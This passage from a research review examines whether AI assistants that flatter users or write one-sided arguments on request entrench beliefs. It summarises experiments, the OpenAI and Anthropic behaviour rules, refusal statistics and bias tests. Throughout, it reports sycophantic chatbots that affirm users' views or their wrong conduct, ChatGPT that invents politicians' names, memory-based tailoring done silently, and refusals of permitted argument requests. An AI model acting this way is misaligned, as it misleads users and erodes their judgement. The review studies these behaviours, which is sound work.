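The jump to 42.9% is the best evidence that agreeable answers can make the next question more one-sided. It comes to about one and a half queries per person, compared with half a query in the neutral group. The evidence on attitudes is weaker. The shift of 0.27 fell just short of being significantly different from the neutral group's (p = 0.053), and the researchers did not randomly assign people to that group alongside the others. Attitude change did not differ significantly between the agreeing and opposing systems, which they did assign at random.

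The opposing system hardly made people's questions less one-sided. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may adapt to whoever they are talking to, as they do with accents and vocabulary. But if that were the whole explanation, a system that argued against people should have shifted their questions towards its side. Perhaps people follow up points they like and ignore the rest. Still, the opposing system seemed to make essays more balanced, so people used some of what it told them even though they did not ask for more of it.

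By contrast, *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* found that replies disagreeing with people's views made them more inclined to look for agreeing information. In its experiment, 970 people received ChatGPT replies that agreed with their view, disagreed with it or were balanced, and they found the disagreeing replies least credible. This fits the 1981 store-manager experiment, in which people who had just read something supportive were less interested in reading more of it. Agreement made people's requests more one-sided in one experiment and disagreement did in another, and it is hard to say which would happen to someone who had asked for the agreement.

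### What people type when left alone

The same project gives the best evidence on prompts that people write freely. In two samples of just over 500 people each, *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* found limited evidence that people's prompts to ChatGPT sought agreeing information, and no evidence that they avoided the other side. When 495 people could instead choose from previews of arguments for both sides, they showed the familiar preference for arguments that agreed with them.

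A likely reason is that people write prompts to find out something they don't know. The resident can tell at a glance which of two finished arguments she will enjoy. But when she has to think of a question, "how tall will they be?" may come to mind before anything that takes a side.

Some users also try to correct for flattery. *Patterns in the Use of ChatGPT for Information Validation* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Evelyn Jonas about some 50 Germans who were sceptical of nuclear power. They watched a video in favour of it, which left many of them angry or alarmed, and then researched the subject with ChatGPT and any other tools they liked. They expected ChatGPT to agree with them and worded their prompts to prevent this. About half of their first prompts were neutral, a quarter were ambivalent, and only a small share asked for arguments on one side, although Festinger would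 have expected people in this situation to look for reassurance.

These people knew researchers were watching and were interviewed about their choices afterwards, so they probably took more care than usual. They were less careful about checking the answers. Half asked ChatGPT for sources but barely skimmed them. Similarly, in Sharma and colleagues' first two chat groups, adding source links did not change how one-sided people's questions were, and people opened fewer than one link per session.

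The Germans felt calmer and more confirmed after the session with ChatGPT, but it doesn't seem to have restored their old view. The video had made them slightly more willing to see benefits in nuclear power, and that change was still present after the session and at a follow-up six weeks later.

Users' choice of assistant can also tilt what they get, before they ask anything. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot for checking news headlines. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning one, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. The lower figure for conservatives doesn't necessarily show that they were more open-minded, because 75.4% of moderates also chose the left-leaning chatbot, which may have been more appealing. Compared with moderates, conservatives leaned towards their own side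 more than liberals did.

### Old chatbots and newer ones

The main experiments used chatbots that are now several generations old. Leung and Urminsky used ChatGPT 3.5, and Sharma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. No one appears to have repeated either set of experiments on a current model. This gap matters because an assistant can respond to a tilted question in ways that a search box cannot.

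Leung and Urminsky noticed that Microsoft's Bing search engine, which ran on GPT-4, sometimes rewrote a query before searching, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did not do this reliably, and when they repeated the caffeine experiment on it with 296 people, the wording of the query still affected their beliefs.

Newer models may also behave differently from the agreeing system in Sharma and colleagues' second experiment. In tests by Adas and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with a user's stated belief 51.5% of the time and disagreed 48.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro agreed 50.3% of the time and disagreed 42.1% of the time. The remaining answers took no side. These tests involved no human readers, so they did not measure how a tilted question to a newer assistant affects the person who asks it.

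### What chat logs can and cannot show

Records of real conversations should show how often people ask for one side. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. Only 3.9% touched on politics, even with a broad definition that included questions about benefits and government forms. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar share, 3.5%, for American users in one of the same collections.

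Of the political messages, 64.7% asked for information or explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, 11.8% involved processing a document, and 9.4% expressed an opinion or argued a point. This suggests that people use chatbots much more for political questions than for political argument. But questions can be tilted too, and none of these categories separates out requests for one side. "What are the harms of rent control?" would count as seeking information, and "write the case against rent control" as writing.

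To detect selective exposure, researchers need to know what users believe as well as how often they make one-sided requests. In the largest collection, users stated a position in only 8.2% of political conversations. If someone asks for the case against rent control without giving an opinion, a researcher cannot tell from the log whether that person is a landlord or a tenant.

Conversations that users had chosen to share publicly were far more opinionated, with a stated position in 27.8% of the political ones. Anyone who relies on the exchanges that circulate online will therefore overestimate how often people bring their politics to chatbots. Zu found that American users' political messages became more opinionated, emotional and extreme just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump, compared with just before, while those of users elsewhere did not.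 The share of one-sided requests may well also jump at such times, when they matter most.

Researchers already have data they could use to count one-sided writing requests. For *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) collected about 32,000 real prompts on political issues and identified some 8,700 as requests for help with writing. They wanted neutral templates for testing models, so they had annotators delete any words that asked for a particular slant. For example, a request for a positive poem about Trump getting indicted became a request for a poem about an unnamed issue. Annotators could instead have counted how many of the 8,700 requests named a side, although that count would include some poems and school essays.

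*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) measured how often people ask chatbots leading questions about medical treatments, such as whether a particular drug would work for a condition instead of which drug would be best. A language model identified leading questions in about 23% of messages asking about treatments and in about a third of the conversations where treatment came up. In a human check of 100 classifications, 88% were correct.

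Leading questions often came after an earlier question about treatment, so people may narrow their questions as a conversation goes on. This need not be bias. Someone who has just read about five drugs will naturally ask about one of them, and the assistant can still answer no to "will this work for me?" But two clinicians reviewed 75 of the leading questions and agreed that 18 (24%) asked about an inappropriate treatment, in which case an agreeable answer could harm the user.

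### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people choose a side, request an argument for it and then report what they believed. Leung and Urminsky wrote the ChatGPT queries themselves in one experiment. In another, they let people write their own, but asked them to learn about a topic rather than request an argument for one side. Sharma and colleagues let people ask for one side, but their neutral system would not simply argue that side, and their biased systems took a side without being asked.

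*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) is partly relevant because it had people argue about politics with a chatbot in a role-playing game set at a party. But the researchers decided whether each person would argue for or against their own view, and the chatbot provoked people into producing the arguments themselves, which is very different from reading a finished defence of a position.

No published experiment seems to have let users request the argument themselves. A good one would let people request either side or both, and would record their attitudes, their certainty and what they asked for next. Each member of a second group would receive the same text as someone in the first group, without having asked for it. If a resident became more opposed to new flats after requesting a brief, but a neighbour with the same views who was given the same brief unasked did not, then requesting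 it would have made the difference.

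## What do assistants do when asked to argue one side?

If the resident types "write the case against it" into ChatGPT or Claude, she will almost certainly get it, because OpenAI and Anthropic want their assistants to comply. Both companies publish accounts of how their models should behave, and both want balance by default but a good one-sided argument when the user asks for one.

### OpenAI's rules

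Under OpenAI's public rulebook, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), the assistant should by default describe the significant views on a disputed question and give the strongest arguments for each. Each view should get attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it. But if a user asks for one perspective, from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, the assistant should generally provide it.

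One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles the resident's request. A user asks for an argument that cities should limit buildings to three storeys. The approved answer begins arguing for the limit immediately, citing the human scale of low buildings and the life of the street. The rejected answer refuses because, it says, height limits could stop cities from growing sustainably and make people rely more on cars. A supporter of the limit would learn more about the other side from the rejected answer, at least in the excerpts that OpenAI prints.

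In another example, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. OpenAI again rejects refusing, but its approved answer first acknowledges that the regime was responsible for millions of deaths. OpenAI gives no general rule for when an argument needs such a preface, though these two examples suggest that mass murder calls for one, unlike planning policy. OpenAI also says the assistant should argue against the user on request, as when someone writes that taxes are bad and invites it to change their mind.

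OpenAI ranks its instructions to assistants by authority, and users can override the instruction to be balanced only explicitly. The resident does so by asking the assistant to "write the case against it", but if she only mentions that she hates the plan, the answer should stay as balanced as before. Similarly, OpenAI says the assistant should not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding unless somebody explicitly tells it to. It can therefore leave lower rents out of the resident's brief, but not out of its answer to "should they build the flats?"

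The rules are less clear about a directional question such as "what are the harms of it?" OpenAI wants the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user phrases an objective question. But harms and benefits are different facts, and a list of harms is a complete answer to a question about harms. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how the assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. That should help with "why will the flats increase crime?", which assumes something that may be false, but probably not with "what are the harms of it?", since almost any building does some harm.

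People can also get a one-sided answer because somebody else asked for it. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models give them a point of view. In its example, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and when a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, it simply answers no. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. If the protest group put such a chatbot on its website, a newcomer to the street could ask it a neutral question and get the group's side of the argument. In ChatGPT itself, OpenAI wants to prevent outside developers from introducing biases that would stop users from forming informed opinions.

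OpenAI published a new version of these rules on October 29, 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model can still take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

One change might still affect requested arguments. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to do more than interpret the specific instructions they receive. A passage Mowshowitz quotes tells the model to consider how users might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to raise these where appropriate, while leaving the decision to them. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. An assistant could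 reasonably apply the same thinking to the resident's speech and warn her that the planning committee will ask about rents, but it could equally conclude that she knows what she is doing. As Constantin notes, OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the new rules.

### Anthropic's rules and the US order

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists similar aims. Claude should err towards balanced information on political questions, avoid volunteering political opinions, and give the best case for most viewpoints if asked. The standard for that case is fairly demanding. Claude should describe each side's views in a way that side would recognise and support, which Anthropic calls the "Ideological Turing Test". A brief of half-hearted objections to the flats would fail this test, because the protest group would not accept it as its own.

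Some of the character traits on which Anthropic has trained Claude since early 2024 discourage one-sided argument. One is a commitment not to generate rhetoric that could "unduly alter people's political views" or serve as propaganda. Another is to explain different perspectives rather than defend only liberal or conservative positions. Persuasive essays are rhetoric meant to alter people's views, so whether the first trait rules them out depends largely on the meaning of "unduly". It presumably allows the resident's three-minute speech and rules out a thousand leaflets tailored to different voters, but Anthropic leaves many cases in between to the model's judgement.

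That is deliberate, since Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules in *Claude's Constitution*, which now has final authority over Claude's intended character. They want Claude to help people substantively, without hedging everything, and to treat them as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. They also distinguish helpfulness from naive instruction-following and from pleasing the user. The resident could therefore expect a wholehearted brief, perhaps with a note about rents if Claude judged that she would want one. OpenAI's three-storey example makes it easier to predict what she would get.

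The United States government has taken a similar position on requested opinions. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. A model that wrote a strong brief for each neighbour could therefore comply with the order.

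### How often models comply

Assistants rarely refuse. Anthropic tested six leading models on 2,700 political requests in November 2025, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused most often, at 9% of requests. Anthropic's own two models refused 3% and 5%, and xAI's Grok 4 refused almost none.

*SpecEval* (2025) turned the published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 2,360 test prompts, collected responses from 16 models, and used language models to judge whether each response followed the rule. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgemental refusals. GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but did worse at avoiding political manipulation. It may be easier to train a model to supply a view than to withhold one.

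### The Paired Prompts test

Anthropic's Paired Prompts test is meant to measure whether a model writes better essays for one side than for the other, which refusal rates don't show. The testers write two versions of the same request on a contested topic, one from each political side. On American health care, for example, they might ask for a persuasive essay on the Democratic policy and, in a separate conversation, one on the Republican policy. A second model then grades the answers on three criteria.

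- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side, either by presenting its views or through caveats and qualifications such as "however" and "although".
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

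Anthropic used 1,350 pairs covering 150 topics and nine kinds of task. Some tasks, such as "write a persuasive essay", plainly asked for an argument. Others asked the model to evaluate evidence, give an opinion or tell a funny story.

| Model | Even-handedness | Answers acknowledging the other side | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | near zero |
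| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | below 31% | below 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

The "below" figures follow from Anthropic's statements that the other four models acknowledged opposing views most often and that Llama 4 refused most. Anthropic first reported Sonnet 4.5's figure in the middle column as 28% and corrected it to 35% eleven days later.

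Gemini was the most even-handed of the six models, but it was also one of the two that mentioned the other side least. A model can evidently treat two users equally well while giving neither much information about the other's case.

The middle column probably overstates how much of the other side people get when they ask for an argument. It averages over all the tasks, including requests to evaluate evidence, where a competent answer ought to raise objections. Persuasive essays very likely raise them less often. An answer also counts as including the other side if it contains a single caveat, although Leung and Urminsky found that people's beliefs moved with ChatGPT's replies even when those replies included caveats. A low figure need not be a fault, since some tasks, such as writing a funny story about a senator, don't call for the other side.

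The scores call for some caution because the grader in the main analysis, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the models being graded. Anthropic checked it on a subsample and found that GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the even-handedness judgements, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. This makes simple favouritism unlikely, but it doesn't show that the graders were right, since two language models may well overlook the same subtle slant.

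The comparison between companies is less reliable. Anthropic ran its own models with the system prompt from its website, standing instructions that included its rules on political balance, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness, so this difference may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5, though Gemini scored highest without one. Llama 4 scored 66% even with its system prompt, far enough behind that the set-up is unlikely to be the whole reason.

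These scores are also a year old. OpenAI, for example, retired GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, so the 89% score is for a model that ChatGPT users can no longer choose.

### A hundred users

Suppose 100 people live on the resident's street, 50 who support the flats and 50 who oppose them. Each asks the same assistant to argue their side, and all of them get equally good essays. If a grader matched each supporter with an opponent, all 50 pairs would pass and the assistant would score 100% for even-handedness, even though each person had read only their own side.

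Now suppose the assistant gives everyone both sides, whatever they ask for. It again scores 100% for even-handedness, because it treats supporters and opponents alike. That score can't distinguish it from the first assistant, which gives users nothing they disagree with. On opposing perspectives, the first assistant would score 0% and the second 100%. But if the first assistant added a caveat to 46% of its essays, Opus 4.1's overall rate, 54 of 100 users would still have read nothing from the other side, and the other 46 might have read only one sentence.

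The test also gives each side equal weight, but users may ask for one side more often than the other. If 90 residents asked for an essay against the flats and 10 asked for one in favour, the assistant would write all 100 and still be even-handed, but someone counting the essays might think it was campaigning against the flats.

Making an assistant more even-handed can increase the supply of arguments that support users' existing views. Suppose an assistant wrote full essays for supporters of a position and three weak bullet points for opponents. It would fail a test of even-handedness, but opponents would get less material to reinforce their view. Making the assistant fair would mean giving them a better case for what they already believe. This is hardly a reason to want biased assistants, which would be unfair to opponents and would help only one camp make its case.

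None of this is a flaw in the Paired Prompts test, which Anthropic designed to detect political bias, but a score of 97% is not evidence that an assistant protects people from hearing only their own side. Finding that out would require following individual users over time and recording which sides they asked for and read. The test examines one answer to one short prompt, so it would miss the resident who asked for the case against the flats on Monday and the case for them on Tuesday, as well as the neighbour who asked for five versions of the same brief.

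### Taking the user's side without being asked

Everyone in that example knew which side they had asked for. An assistant may also lean, without being asked, towards a view suggested by the wording of a question or by information about the user. The user then has less reason to suspect that the answer is one-sided.

Even-handedness scores are also a poor guide to this. If the resident asks "it's a terrible idea, isn't it?" and her neighbour asks "it's a great idea, isn't it?", an assistant that agrees warmly with both could get full marks for fairness, because it has given them equal depth and engagement. To detect this flattery, a tester has to check whether the two answers contradict each other, or compare each with the answer to a neutral question.

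Adas and colleagues came close to such a check with their mirrored prompts, and found that a stated belief alone hardly affected the models' yes-or-no answers. But those answers leave out most of what an assistant writes. A model could decline to call the flats a terrible idea and still write four of its five paragraphs about the traffic and shade they would cause.

OpenAI has also looked at how answers are worded. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news report on the company's research into political bias, describes tests for several behaviours, including amplifying a user's emotional political language and covering only one side of a contested topic. If the resident wrote that greedy developers are destroying her street, an assistant that replied in the same terms would be adopting her framing, even if all its facts were correct. The news report objects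 that OpenAI never defines "bias", so a good result would show only that ChatGPT avoids certain habits, not that it is objective.

The available evidence from real conversations is mostly about personal matters. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, a 2026 Anthropic study quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions, so the rates elsewhere were presumably lower. In relationship conversations, the assistant usually has only one person's account, which makes it easy to take that person's side. A conversation about a local planning row can easily become similar if the resident begins by asking about building heights and ends by asking whether her neighbour is being selfish.

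An assistant's memory of its user may matter more than the wording of any one question. Adas and colleagues gave their models a single sentence stating a belief, whereas an assistant with a memory may have months of conversations to draw on. Single prompts cannot test the effect of that history, as a small study described in Columbia Journalism Review did. In that study, some assistants tailored a news update to the user's politics.

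OpenAI's October 2026 rules add guidance on using past chats and memories. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adjust its answers to what it knows about the user, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request, and should do this silently or naturally where possible. That is sensible if the resident wants a recipe and the model remembers that she is a vegetarian. But if it remembers that she opposes the flats and she asks a neutral question about them, a silent adjustment could give her something close to the brief she might have requested. Because she hadn't asked for a one-sided answer, she might not realise she had been given one.

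## Do agreeing chatbots make beliefs more extreme?

Experiments on agreeing chatbots mostly test agreement the user hasn't asked for. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people.

In the first experiment that Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans rated how much they agreed with gun control and how sure they were, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and then gave both ratings again. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm one group's views and question another's. A third group discussed gun control with the chatbot, which had no special instructions, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health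 care with 1,019 participants.

The agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04, figures that appear to come from the first experiment. On a scale from 1 to 7, like the one the resident used to rate the flats, 2.68% of the range is about 0.16 of a point, as if one resident in six moved from 2 to 1 and the others stayed where they were. The shift was small, but it followed one short conversation on a subject that most Americans had presumably made up their minds about years before. Sharma and colleagues' agreeing search system had moved attitudes in the same direction, but their study had too few people to be sure.

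The chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, which surprised the researchers. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, OpenAI has admitted that some versions of GPT-4o were "overly flattering or agreeable". If even that model did not clearly make views on gun control more extreme by default, the effect in the agreeing group came largely from the researchers' instruction. But with roughly 270 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect half as large as the agreeing group's.

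Conversation itself may explain some of the rise in certainty. In the user studies of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday matters with one of four chatbots (one objective, one ordinary and two flattering). Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, and the rise did not differ significantly between the chatbots. Conversation alone can't explain Rathje and colleagues' result, because their disagreeing chatbots made people less certain. But their control group talked about pets, so some of the 4.04 points could come simply from discussing gun control.

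Rathje and colleagues reported in the first version of their preprint, from September 2025, that disagreeing chatbots reduced both the extremity and the certainty of people's views. Iyer puts the fall in extremity at 2.28 points relative to the control group, which is the right comparison for judging whether these chatbots moderated people's views. The gap between the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots is about five points, but nearly half of it came from the disagreeing chatbot, so treating the whole gap as the effect of agreement would almost double the estimate of that effect. This matters for the third experiment, where the published comparisons are between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots.

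### Facts or flattery

An agreeing chatbot usually tells the resident both that she is right to be angry and that the street already has more cars than spaces. Rathje and colleagues designed their third experiment, with 1,183 people, to find out which kind of statement changes people's opinions.

The researchers split the agreeing chatbot into two versions, one that affirmed people's views with supporting facts and one that affirmed them without any facts. They split the disagreeing chatbot in the same way. To check that results did not depend on one company's model, they used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

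When the chatbots supplied facts, people who talked to the agreeing one ended up with more extreme attitudes than people who talked to the disagreeing one. There was no such difference when the chatbots supplied no facts. Rathje and colleagues concluded that one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty. Validation instead affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

If this is right, an argument written on request has the part of sycophancy that changes opinions but not the part that people enjoy. When the resident asks an assistant to "write the case against it", she gets paragraphs about parking and shade, and probably no praise. She might find them rather dull and still end up more opposed to the flats. Users' enjoyment would then be a poor guide to how much an assistant influences them.

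The experiment is less conclusive about how one-sided facts affect people whose views they support. The two fact-giving chatbots may have differed because supportive facts made people more extreme, because opposing facts made them more moderate, or both. Both is the most likely explanation, since people in Guess and Coppock's experiment on the death penalty moved in the direction of whatever evidence they received.

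Finding a clear difference between one pair of groups but not another does not show that the two differences are unequal. Validation alone might have an effect too small to detect with about 240 people per group. Most people with a view on abortion have already heard others on their side say that they are right, so further praise may have little effect. Praise might do more on a subject that is new to them.

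*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) tested facts and flattery on a less familiar subject, ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order instead of picking one. The researchers randomly gave people search answers that favoured or opposed the system, in either a neutral or a highly flattering tone. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own.

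This supports Rathje and colleagues' finding that content matters more than tone, but not their finding that tone has no effect on attitudes. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. If flattery had an "independent" effect in the usual statistical sense, it shifted attitudes in the same direction whether the information favoured the system or opposed it. People who have just been complimented may feel warmer towards whatever they are reading about, which is different from becoming more entrenched in their views.

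The researchers also assigned the slant in this experiment at random, regardless of what people already believed. Its strong effect is therefore evidence of persuasion, and only indirectly of reinforcement. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both the slant and the flattery. By analogy, a one-sided answer about the flats should influence a newcomer to the street more than the resident, who has spent three months on the subject.

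### Choosing the assistant that agrees

Across their three experiments, Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose them over the disagreeing ones. Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

This is selective exposure in the choice of assistant rather than the choice of article. It could matter more than choosing one congenial article, because the choice of assistant affects every answer that follows. It is also harder to notice, because a person who picks the assistant that seems least biased will think they are choosing the better one, while someone who buys a partisan newspaper generally knows its politics.

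People still lean towards agreement when a neutral option is available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people held short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then picked the one they would most like to continue talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. People who picked it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective. So some people can recognise and want a more objective adviser, though they were a minority here.

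Other results suggest that people dislike bluntness more than they want flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people rated the objective chatbot lower on respect than the most flattering one (3.66 against 4.47), but their ratings of the ordinary chatbot did not differ significantly from their ratings of either flattering version. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no preference for more sycophancy among 1,500 people who got AI advice on a wide range of decisions.

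In all these studies, people had to discover from conversation which chatbot agreed with them. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) instead gave 293 people a sign of each chatbot's politics beforehand. This was the experiment in which most liberals and most conservatives chose the fact-checker on their own side. The menu listed news outlets each chatbot would use, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. During the conversation, blue and red badges marked the politics of each source.

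People who chose a fact-checking chatbot that shared their politics still accepted corrections. When the chatbots rightly called a headline true, people's trust in it rose by 1.09 on a five-point scale, and when they rightly called one false, trust fell by 0.85. In a companion study, where 412 people had to use both chatbots, the changes were similar (a rise of 0.93 and a fall of 0.78) and the chatbot's politics made little difference. In the study where people chose their chatbot, their trust in false headlines fell slightly less if the headline suited their side.

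The right-leaning chatbot correctly identified 80 to 86% of true headlines and the left-leaning one 88 to 91%, so conservatives who chose the right-leaning chatbot got somewhat less accurate verdicts on true headlines. But He and colleagues had required both chatbots to give a verdict and to cite fact-checking organisations where possible. A partisan chatbot without those rules could be much less accurate, and it would not have to tell its users that a headline they liked was false.

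Americans' choices between real assistants also differ by party. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, draw on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans compared answers from four AI systems and later chose one in a task that paid them for accuracy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan gap was 10.3 percentage points in an initial task and 19.9 in the paid one.

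If people had picked the congenial assistant only for comfort, paying them for accuracy should have narrowed the gap. They may believe that the assistant closer to their politics is more accurate, which would fit Rathje and colleagues' finding that people see chatbots that agree with them as unbiased. Brand loyalty could also contribute. Overall, 71% of people returned to a model they had preferred before. Törnberg and colleagues' calculations imply that about 77% did so when they could see the brand names and 65% when they could not.

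Törnberg and colleagues worry that this sorting could reinforce itself. Companies refine their models using feedback from users, so an assistant with mostly Republican users might drift towards Republican answers and attract more Republicans. To test whether feedback causes this drift, they trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. Depending on the model, the two copies then gave different answers to between 12% and 41% of new survey questions on which the parties are far apart. In a smaller test, the disagreement fell from 31.9% to 3.8% when both copies learned from the same mixed feedback.

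The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, and nobody has tested whether users would respond to the resulting differences by sorting themselves further. An assistant that argues any side on request might even slow that sorting. If the same assistant will argue each neighbour's side well, neither neighbour has much reason to switch to a partisan one.

### Believing answers that are wrong

A congenial answer could also do harm by being false. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) use "Chat-Chamber" to mean a loop in which people trust and absorb congenial but incorrect information from a chatbot without checking it. They asked 114 people in India and Ireland to research LGBTQIA+ politicians in their country using either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google.

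When 25 people in India used ChatGPT to find out whether any state legislator had been openly LGBTQIA+, 22 got a wrong answer, compared with one of the 25 who used Google. Sixteen of the 22 were told there had never been one, and the other six got invented names. All 25 of ChatGPT's answers to a question about village councils were wrong.

Within a week, the researchers interviewed 23 participants from both the ChatGPT and Google groups. Many of the ChatGPT users believed what it had told them, and few had checked. One person in Ireland accepted that a politician was gay partly because the politician had supported gay rights. Another, in India, had never heard of the legislator ChatGPT named, but reasoned that the election date fell within the period covered by its training data.

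These interviews show that people will accept a false answer if it seems plausible, but they are weak evidence that people accept it because it suits their views. Jacob and colleagues did not measure attitudes before and after. Over half of the interviewees called themselves politically liberal, and the most common wrong answer to the first question in India was that the country had never elected such a legislator. That answer is unlikely to have pleased someone hoping for more representation. Some interviewees also said that ChatGPT had given them a new perspective.

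The participants had less chance to check answers than ordinary users, because they were told to use only their assigned tool until the end of the task. The chatbot is also long out of date, but He and colleagues found something similar with GPT 5.1, a much newer model. When their chatbots called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by about one point, roughly as much as it rose when the chatbots were right. This happened with chatbots of either political leaning, so people seem to believe an assistant's wrong answers whether or not it shares their politics.

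### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found much larger effects than Rathje and colleagues did, but they studied quarrels between people instead of politics. They first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. This seems to mean percentage points, since the human approval rate in one of the comparisons was 0%. That comparison used Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, and the models approved in 51% of cases.

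They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from such a post and read a reply that either took their side or said they were at fault. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the difference between the agreeing and disapproving replies, on scales from 1 to 7.

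| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's warmth | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the supposed adviser | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effect was smallest for real disputes, where people knew the other person and had presumably thought about the matter before, but at 1.04 points it was still about 17% of the scale. In Rathje and colleagues' study of gun control, the equivalent gap between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots was about 5 percentage points. People have probably heard most of the arguments about guns, whereas a private quarrel hasn't been debated publicly and the user gives the chatbot only one account of it.

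As with the five-point gap, some of the difference must come from the disapproving replies. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral group, because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Having an assistant take no side may therefore not be enough to avoid sycophancy. If the resident complains that her neighbour is selfish and the assistant merely acknowledges her frustration, she may think it agrees with her.

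The agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so here too the user got a selective account. When people wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one. People still rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to use the same adviser again. They often called the agreeing chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest".

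People's judgements did not differ significantly depending on whether the researchers said the reply came from a person or an AI, although people trusted the supposed AI less. When the adviser agreed with them, people who thought it more objective became more convinced that they were in the right. The researchers did not assign these impressions at random, so people may also have called an adviser objective because it had convinced them.

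### When the user asks for the slant

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose which side the chatbot would take, and participants did not know that anyone had chosen it, whereas the resident who types "write the case against it" chooses the side herself.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could say afterwards whether the chatbot had mostly agreed or disagreed with them, but they didn't know that it would have agreed whatever they believed. To someone who doesn't know this, agreement from an apparently neutral machine looks like independent confirmation. The resident knows that she ordered her brief, so on Batista and Griffiths' reasoning about selected examples, experiments with a hidden slant will probably overstate how much the brief hardens her view.

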